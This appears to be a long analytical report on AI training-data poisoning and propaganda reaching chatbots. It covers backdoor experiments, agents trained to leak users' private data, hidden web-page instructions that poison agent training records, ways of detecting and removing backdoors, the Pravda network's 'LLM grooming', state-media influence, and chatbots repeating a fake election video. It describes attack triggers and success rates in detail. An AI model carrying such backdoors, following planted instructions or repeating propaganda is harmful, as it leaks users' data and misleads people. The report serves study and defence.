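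Attackers are also limited by their access to training data. Anthropic argues that their main difficulty is getting any particular page into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. This makes the number 250 less important in practice, but it doesn't make the finding that scale gives no protection any less important.

The experiment does not show that 250 articles can change a model's political answers. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish in response to a phrase that would otherwise not have appeared in its training data. A claim about the war in Ukraine has no such phrase, and it competes with everything else about the war in the training data. We can therefore learn little from the result about the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in bulk.

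Alber and colleagues came closer to that question in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced a small part of the training text with false medical articles and used no trigger, so the falsehoods could affect any relevant answer. Replacing 0.001 percent of the tokens made models more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. In one experiment, they generated 2,000 anti-vaccine articles for about $5 and inserted them into a 100-billion-token dataset, which increased harmful content by 4.8 percent.

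That attack used about a million tokens of poison, more than twice as many as the 250 documents contained, but it shifted the model's output modestly instead of changing it almost completely. A modest shift in answers about vaccines could still do more harm than gibberish, because nobody would notice it. Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would require 40,000 articles. They assumed that the required percentage of poisoned data stays fixed as the dataset grows, which was not true for the gibberish backdoor. The assumption may still hold for falsehoods that need no trigger, since the number of true statements about vaccines grows with the dataset, but neither experiment settles this.

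### Poisoned records for training agents

Developers often train an AI agent by having it imitate records of another agent's work. Each record pairs what that agent saw, such as a web page, with what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added records in which the agent saw a trigger and responded by sending the user's private information to an outside server.

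In a test based on customer service for a shop, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1 percent of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97 percent. Those 100 records made up 2.5 percent of the training data. Web browsing required more poisoned records, with the first leaks at 225 and a 99 percent success rate at 454. The sharp threshold resembles the one between 100 and 250 documents in pretraining, but here the planted behaviour was harmful. The choice of trigger also made a large difference. With 5 percent of the web data poisoned, a trigger that read like a normal page description worked 98 percent of the time, while a random string of similar length worked 8 percent of the time.

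Boisvert and colleagues' most original attack needed no access to the training data. Many developers now collect training records by having an agent browse or use tools unsupervised. The researchers placed hidden instructions in pages that this agent visited. The agent followed some of them, and a new agent trained on its records learned to follow the same instructions. This turned prompt injection, usually a one-off attack, into a lasting vulnerability. The training raised the hidden text's success rate against the new agent from 17 to 100 percent on shop tasks and from 41 to 92 percent on web tasks.

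Screening missed many of the poisoned records. The researchers tried four AI models that developers use to flag unsafe content. On the records from the compromised web pages, the best model caught 69 percent of the poisoned ones and raised no false alarms, but missed more than 370. On the shop records, the strictest model caught 21 percent of the poisoned ones and also flagged half of the clean ones, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. Judging a single action without its context is hard, since sending customer data to a server may be what the job requires.

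A developer might not think to look for a backdoor, either, because the agent improved with training. Its success at shop tasks rose from 23 to 44 percent, even though one record in twenty was poisoned.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data made little difference in the pretraining experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can create a backdoor that the poison alone does not. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through such lists.

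The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of the poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without any clean ones produced German in at most 4 percent of answers.

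Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous. Each list contains both the name Michael and a number task, and the model mostly learns to associate the German with the task. The German therefore doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where there is no number task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

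A simple regression model expresses the idea:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training pulls back towards the original model, for the task and for the name. With a at 50, c at 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76 percent. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the curve, so the closeness of 76 percent to the measured 72 percent does not independently confirm the formula.

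The effect also appeared without number lists or copies of the same model. Training on obsolete bird names made Qwen answer as if it lived in the 19th century, and adding modern bird names raised the rate of such answers from 8 to 72 percent when the prompt contained the trigger. Unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect. All of these results come from fine-tuning small models on data the researchers built for the purpose, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining.

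The result undermines an obvious precaution for a company that buys training data, which is to train a test model on the supplier's dataset first. The company could find nothing wrong with the test model, then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing its own clean examples into the dataset. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

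### Finding and removing a backdoor

Many companies never see the training data for the models they use, so they would have to find a backdoor in the weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI for several years from 2020 to work out how to do this. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

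Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when analysts have reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It did better on larger models in the programme's tests, but it takes a great deal of computing, and the number of possible text triggers is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. A trigger may also be a subject or a turn in the conversation, with no fixed wording to search for. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models have made the traditional detection methods obsolete.

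The programme also found that models develop triggers nobody planted. An image classifier trained on photos where most cows stand on grass may identify cows by the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a backdoor. A detector can find such a weakness but can't show whether anyone planted it, which makes it difficult to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

In one experiment with better results, researchers recorded the internal activity of 40 language models on inputs with and without a known trigger, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a triggered input above an untriggered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. But the researchers needed labelled examples of the trigger to train the probes, so a company could use one only to flag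 inputs that trigger a backdoor it had already discovered.

Even comparing detection tools is difficult. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, describes a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, in which the ranking of the tools depended heavily on how each model had acquired its behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that monitors changes in the weights. It caught every attack but also flagged at least 97 percent of harmless tasks, which they attribute to the data they used to teach the detector what was normal.

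Further training greatly weakened backdoors in some experiments but not in others. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. But when Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean records, the agents still leaked information in over 90 percent of triggered tasks in an airline customer-service test and in all triggered web tasks. Rewarding an agent for completing its tasks made it better at them but left the backdoor intact.

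The results probably differ because training on English answers to German questions directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas the agents' clean records showed normal work and contained nothing that discouraged leaking data. The agents' earlier training data had also been heavily poisoned, at a quarter or half of the total. A defender who knows the hidden behaviour can train against it, but otherwise has to guess. Reese and colleagues regard removing such behaviour completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem.

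### Comparison with Thompson's compiler

Training resembles compiling, with data as the source code and weights as the binary. Thompson corrupted the compiler and left the source code clean. Data poisoning leaves the training program alone and corrupts the data, so inspecting the data can in principle reveal a poisoned document, although no person can read 260 billion tokens.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2005) describes a good test for Thompson's trick. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should exactly match the suspect compiler's original binary. The test works because the source and the rules of the language determine what the program should do, and because compilers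 can be made to produce the same output every time.

Retraining a poisoned model on the same data with a trusted program would plant the same backdoor again. Two training runs can also end with different weights without any tampering, so a mismatch does not prove that a model was poisoned. A checksum confirms that a customer has the file the developer published, but it cannot show whether the training data was poisoned. Checksums and signatures are more useful when the hidden behaviour is in the ordinary files that come with a model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built an attack in which a script and a settings file together altered a model's answers while its weights stayed clean. An engineer can compare such files with the original release and replace them.

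Whether the backdoor is new in kind therefore depends on who has to deal with it. A developer who kept the training data and learns the trigger can search for it, delete the documents that contain it and retrain. Retraining may cost millions of dollars, but the repair is the same as rebuilding a corrupted program from clean source, so for that developer the backdoor differs only in degree. Poison like the number lists would be harder to find, because the trigger was a common name and the text around it looked harmless.

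Experts can analyse a binary and often repair it, but they have no dependable way to do either with the weights of a large language model. A company that has only the weights is therefore worse off than one that has only a binary, and this danger meets the test for being new in kind. The company can still switch to another model, provided the new supplier did not start from the same weights or data.

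## Propaganda in AI training data and search results: the Pravda network and state media

Researchers who poisoned models in the laboratory could put their documents straight into the training data, but propagandists have to get theirs collected by web crawlers and past developers' filters, or reach a chatbot through the searches it runs. Many researchers believe that a group of pro-Russian websites, the Pravda network, exists mainly for this purpose. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it and repeat its claims. Two audits of whether the tactic works had very different results in the spring of 2025. Chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers in one audit and supported Kremlin disinformation in 5 percent in the other.

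### Millions of articles, few readers

The Pravda network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network's sites carry no original reporting. They copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, under domain names such as NATO.news-pravda.com.

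The American Sunlight Project put the Pravda network's output at 3.6 million articles a year in early 2025. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a later NewsGuard audit, puts it at 6.3 million for 2025, on nearly 300 sites. Daily counts vary more. According to the website Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, against about 6,000 in 2024. The American Sunlight Project's figure implies about 10,000 a day. All of these researchers agree that the output is growing.

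Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. One of its English sites had 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. Researchers infer that its content is intended for machines, and some evidence supports this. Viginum found that the operators use search engine optimisation, which makes pages rank higher in search results. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

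DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study from the Atlantic Council's digital research group, calls it almost certain that the network aims to shape chatbots' answers. This is still an inference, as none of these researchers cites an internal document like the KGB's 1985 telegram about AIDS, and NewsGuard does not show that Dougan runs the network. Operators might also publish millions of articles that nobody reads to impress their funders with large numbers.

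### Thirty-three percent and five percent

NewsGuard published its audit in March 2025. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a response to the audit that used answers collected that April, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October 2025.

| | NewsGuard | Harvard study |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
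| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 (33.55%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The prompts explain part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, and some of these included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot that complies has failed, but it has not deceived the person asking. Another third assumed that the claim was true. Six of the ten chatbots answered "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as if he had. NewsGuard's headline figure combines all three styles of prompt. Style also mattered when ISD later put 300 queries in five languages to four chatbots. Russian state-linked sources appeared in almost a quarter of answers to malicious queries but in just over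 10 percent of answers to neutral ones, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, an online summary of the work. The Harvard researchers' choice of prompts tended to lower their figure, since three of the 13 concerned falsehoods that reputable outlets had already debunked.

More of the difference comes from how the answers were coded. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a rumour and advises caution, whereas the Harvard researchers counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of including answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published scoring rules class those answers as "debunk", so the criticism applies only to cautious answers that neither confirm nor debunk the claim.

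The results also depended on which chatbots were tested. In the Harvard study, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 failing answers, and Microsoft's Copilot supplied nearly all of the Pravda links. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi, which had the highest failure rate, 57 percent, in a later NewsGuard test of false news claims in general.

The Harvard researchers' 416 answers count as closer to 52 independent ones, one for each pairing of prompt and chatbot, so their sample is effectively smaller than NewsGuard's, although the two look about equal in size. The researchers entered each of their 13 prompts eight times in each of four chatbots, but the repeats added little because three of the chatbots gave a different verdict on the claim only 3 to 4 percent of the time. A different choice of 13 prompts could easily have changed the result, and the researchers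 call the audit preliminary. NewsGuard's result also rests on a small sample of only 15 claims.

The audits are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites. NewsGuard found links in 12 percent of answers, or 16 percent without the two chatbots that never cite sources, and the Harvard study found them in 8 percent. The audits differ mostly on how the chatbots used the material. In the Harvard study, four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation campaigns, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

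### Grooming or a gap in the news

The Harvard researchers attribute the links to data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. Instead, 14 links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from equally specific prompts about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts on well-known falsehoods produced none.

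This is good evidence that Pravda has not changed what chatbots tell people about subjects that the mainstream press covers well. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because a network that republishes every minor rumour in dozens of languages would produce the same pattern. Grooming and data voids can also occur together, since the manipulators Golebiewski and boyd described filled such gaps on purpose. The study design also made the 20 links from the laboratory prompts almost inevitable, because the researchers wrote those prompts to match stories available only on Pravda sites.

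Both audits left out two sharper tests. One is to ask about a well-covered subject and check whether Pravda pages displace better ones. The other is to switch off web search and check whether a model still repeats claims that only Pravda carried.

People who accept the grooming explanation will want to block the source, while those who accept the data-void explanation will want journalists and fact-checkers to fill the gap. There is a little evidence that filling it works. In November 2025 Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina describes the test as anecdotal, and better models may also have helped.

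### What later audits found

NewsGuard tested chatbots on Pravda claims again two months after its first audit. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of 24 percent, counting non-responses as failures. The March rate, counted the same way, was 52 percent.

The 2026 audits are less consistent. In late April, Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15 percent of answers to typical users' questions, according to Marchl and colleagues. In NewsGuard's seven earlier audits, it had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4 percent of answers to such questions. The 15 percent was three answers out of 20, so a single answer would have changed it by five points. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported in August that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions NPR had developed with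 NewsGuard about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, a July 2026 Euronews report by Nilsson-Julien, drew on an audit involving a different Russian operation. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. The claims included a story that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Researchers tested the claims on five models in English, German and French. In 16.6 percent of answers, the models endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under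 sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

Miller (2026), the report's lead author, writes in a summary, *AI Manipulation*, that the sample was large, at 3,000 answers. Miller calls the five systems frontier models, but they included GPT 4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are small and cheap. OpenAI told Euronews that it had offered GPT 4.1 Mini only to developers, never in ChatGPT, and had since retired it. Miller also says the group configured its pages for machines, and that 98 percent of those Demos checked let AI crawlers copy their text freely. Many ordinary websites do the same, so this figure means little without a comparison.

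The highest estimate comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington that counted citations. It found that major AI platforms cite propaganda aligned with US adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer can cite a source without endorsing it. For example, an answer that sets out Russia's stated reasons for a war may need to link to the Kremlin.

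People who ask neutral questions about well-covered subjects therefore probably rarely get Pravda falsehoods in reply. The danger is greater with claims so new or obscure that nobody has refuted them yet, and propagandists can produce such claims at will.

### Found by search or learned in training

These audits mostly measure what chatbots retrieve from the web rather than what they learned in training. NewsGuard describes grooming as saturating the data that models learn from, but its examples suggest that the chatbots were drawing on search results. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 claiming that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, on 6 March. A developer could not have trained a model on that article and released it in that time, so the chatbot must have found the article online.

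Between 2024 and 2025, the rate at which chatbots repeated false news claims of all kinds rose from 18 to 35 percent. McKenzie Sadeghi, a NewsGuard editor, also attributed this rise to live web search, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. Chatbots now use web search to answer questions about recent events that they used to decline.

Retrieval is the easier problem to fix, because a developer can block a website and change the next answer. Nearly all the Pravda addresses that NewsGuard lists as chatbots' sources, in 2025 and again in 2026, belong to one domain, news-pravda.com, so one rule would block them. NewsGuard makes the fair objection that the network keeps adding domains and that the same stories circulate elsewhere. The operators could move, but a new domain would have to build up its search ranking again.

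In November 2024, DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a source of AI training data. A year later it found roughly 40,000. That is still only about 0.002 percent of one monthly collection, which holds some two billion pages. The Pravda sites make copying easy by giving crawlers a full list of their pages.

Nobody has shown that a model learned from those pages. DFRLab wanted to test a large model that had not yet been fine-tuned into a chatbot, but few companies release one. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could test only older propaganda. The data was more than two years old when DFRLab published, and DFRLab says the model is about two generations behind the leading ones.

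The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not complete articles from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Common Crawl had archived most pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, without their text, because its crawler does not run the code that loads it. Press releases on the same sites were in plain form, and the model could complete one promoting a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War.

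These results show that state media can get into a major model's training data, and that whether it does depends partly on luck and web design. They do not show how the model will answer people's questions. Given the first line of an RT article, a base model tries to continue the article, as it would any other text. The failed tests are also ambiguous, because Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have learned something from them without being able to reproduce them. DFRLab acknowledges that Meta filters its data and that nobody can reconstruct a training set from such tests.

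It still concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and that propagandists who succeed achieve a permanent compromise that only full retraining can fix. It bases this on the 250-document experiment, which does not support the claim. That experiment planted gibberish, not opinions, and the same researchers nearly erased another backdoor with further training. A developer who knew that a model repeated the laboratory story could try similar training. This might fail, as it did with the agents that leaked data, but the damage is not necessarily permanent. Copies of open models will probably last longest, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

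DFRLab advises filtering out propaganda before training, and at least one company has done so. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian firm Tilde prepared data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on blacklists of propaganda outlets. Plenty of pro-Kremlin text remained, so the firm sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. This filter is crude because it also removes independent Russian journalism on those subjects, leaving the model with less information to counter any propaganda that gets through.

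### Influence without an attack

A government that controls most of what people publish in its language can influence a model far more than the Pravda network does, even without intending to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from Chinese newspapers to commercial chatbots in six linked studies.

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with those articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged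 from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blacklist of state outlets would miss most of them.

Companies do not publish the training data of commercial models, so the team tested what the models had memorized. When it gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly.

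Chinese-language text might favour China regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, it answered that China was not an autocracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it was.

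Commercial models showed the predicted pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. On other subjects, they chose each language about equally often. The study also covered 37 countries whose languages few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

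The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and the team accepts that each study, taken alone, has other possible explanations. The experiment with Llama 2 is the strongest evidence of causation, but it used a small model and a training process that may not resemble a commercial one. Several of the chatbots are old, though the team repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication. The team believes the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

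In a July 2026 audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33 percent of answers) than in English (24 percent). They attribute the difference to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

### Who is left for crawlers to read

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much state media gets into training data worldwide. It uses 118 million articles extracted from FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl made for training language models. Its definition of state media includes both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as RT. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39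 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

That rise had two causes. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024 the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell to a fraction of its earlier level as publishers blocked web crawlers. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives controlled outlets about 0.14 percent of English pages in 2013 and about 0.18 percent in 2025, so their share of the whole hardly changed.

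The labels also require care because the researchers applied the 2025 set to every year. By 2025, the monitoring project that supplies them had reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America as state-controlled, so American outlets account for about 9.2 million of the "controlled" English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

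State media makes up a much larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. It supplies 17.8 percent of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, and controlled outlets publish more than half of those pages.

Li and colleagues also tested how passages retrieved from state media affect a model's answers. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. When a model was given passages from one country's outlets, its answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest when the passages came from English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners. Giving a model passages from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages.

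The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. Giving the models state media lowered accuracy in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Giving them Wikipedia passages raised it in 7 of 8, which is expected when Wikipedia is also the standard for accuracy. All four models were old, the newest dating from 2024. The state media tests also included no other sources, whereas a normal web search would return newspapers and encyclopedias as well.

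*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared how often AI systems cite news sites with how many visitors those sites attract. The systems showed no preference for state-controlled outlets when prompted in English. When people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference between languages.

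The ratio reflects a shortfall in citations of commercial outlets, which received only 0.61 times the share that their traffic would predict. State-controlled outlets received almost exactly their predicted share, at 1.01 times. Publishers' blocks on crawlers may be one reason for the shortfall, though Carragher did not test that. The finding rests on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Carragher treats it as a hypothesis for others to check.

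### Compared with manipulating a search engine

Propagandists who target a chatbot's searches are using an old method, except that the chatbot now reads the results and writes the answer. They still have to get their pages to rank well for a question, as manipulators did after the Sutherland Springs shooting. Marketing firms now sell the same service to brands as "generative engine optimisation", and Miller counts more than 50 such firms. Defenders can usually find the source by reading the chatbot's citations, and can remove it by blocking the site.

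A search page lists several headlines with their publishers' names, and the reader chooses among them. A chatbot combines its sources into one answer in its own words, so a claim from Slovakia.news-pravda.com can sound as authoritative as one from Reuters. But a chatbot can also evaluate the sources and reject a claim, which a list of links cannot do. Even in NewsGuard's first audit, chatbots debunked the claim 48 percent of the time. NPR tested search engines alongside chatbots in 2026 and found more reason for caution about some of the AI summaries above search results.

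Exposing a propaganda site can also raise its search ranking, and this was true before chatbots. Search engines rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that news coverage of the Pravda network may have pushed its sites up the rankings. Journalists can avoid this by naming a site without linking to it.

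Propaganda in retrieved search results therefore differs in degree from earlier search-engine manipulation. Propaganda in training data has less in common with that precedent, because the model's answer comes with no citation and nobody can trace it to a page. It more closely resembles what the KGB wanted from the *Patriot* letter, a claim that reaches people without its author's name. In the Chinese case, though, the state's scripts had spread to ordinary websites before any developer collected them, and perhaps nobody meant them for AI models.

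That makes the usual supply-chain response a poor fit. The problem is too much text from one side, often with no false statement to delete, and there is no corrupted version to replace as there was in the SolarWinds case. Developers can filter out some of that text. They can also add what is missing, for example by paying independent publishers for access, since much of the recent imbalance in English appeared when those publishers blocked crawlers.

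## Chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections

Auditors who test chatbots on propaganda choose the claims themselves, often weeks or months after the claims first appear. In October 2026, two cases arose during the campaign itself, while early voting in the midterms was under way. Google and Microsoft tools repeated an accusation from a fake video within a day of its release, and ChatGPT and Perplexity cited websites that posed as local newspapers to promote candidates. The websites' creators apparently wrote them for machines to read, but the video's makers may not have had chatbots in mind.

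### The Talarico video

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X under the name Zyon Lewis posted a video of a man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its author, Jessica Brandt, used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center.

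Talarico did teach at that school, from 2011 to 2013, and the real Zyon Lewis was one of his pupils. Like the KGB's AIDS letter, the video mixed a false accusation with facts that people could confirm. Lewis told Lead Stories (*Fact Check*, 2026) that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had been "a great teacher", and that somebody had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page. He called the video "very bad AI". The speaker's lips did not fully match the sound, and the background hardly moved.

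Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that the accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work, according to the Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). This evidence makes the group the likely source but does not prove it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had publicly identified Russian videos in past elections, but it did not respond to the Associated Press this time. The Russian embassy did not respond either.

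The group had made almost the same accusation in 2024, when it spread a false claim of sexual abuse against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and then the Democratic candidate for vice president. Between the two accusations, it aimed 30 false claims at France and Germany, according to NewsGuard's *Reports*. Microsoft's analysts, quoted by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, describe a routine in which invented journalists and whistleblowers make a scandalous claim in a video, which fake news sites then spread. Storm-1516 also staged the burning of a Trump effigy, which four of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's first Pravda audit reported as a real event.

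A second video that October attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed claims to a former intern, Haya Akbik, who told the Associated Press that they were "completely made up". Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the video a "fairly low-tech fake". AI probably made the Talarico video cheaper or more lifelike than it would have been with an actor, but the group's method hardly depended on AI.

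### The authority of an answer

The chatbots' answers the next morning had less precedent. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The pages it cited did not mention the matter, so readers could not have used them to trace the claim to its source. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

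The question's wording made "yes" correct in a narrow sense, because a video had accused him. A good answer would have added that the accusation came from an unverified account and that no established news outlet had reported it. Three tools' answers on one morning show that this failure can happen, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

Brandt argues that Russia's aims have not changed. Its operatives have long tried to place their material in channels that already have an audience and credibility. In 2016 they used a false persona to publish articles on real alternative news sites, in 2020 they recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 they secretly paid right-leaning American influencers. Brandt sees chatbots as the newest such channel, and says they gave the Talarico claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

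She also says that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The Talarico case does not support this. X can show a video to people who never looked for it, but a chatbot mentions an accusation mainly to people who ask, and few would ask about this one unless they had already heard of it. Those who ask are probably checking whether the story is true, so a false confirmation could do more damage per person than the video did, even if far fewer people received it.

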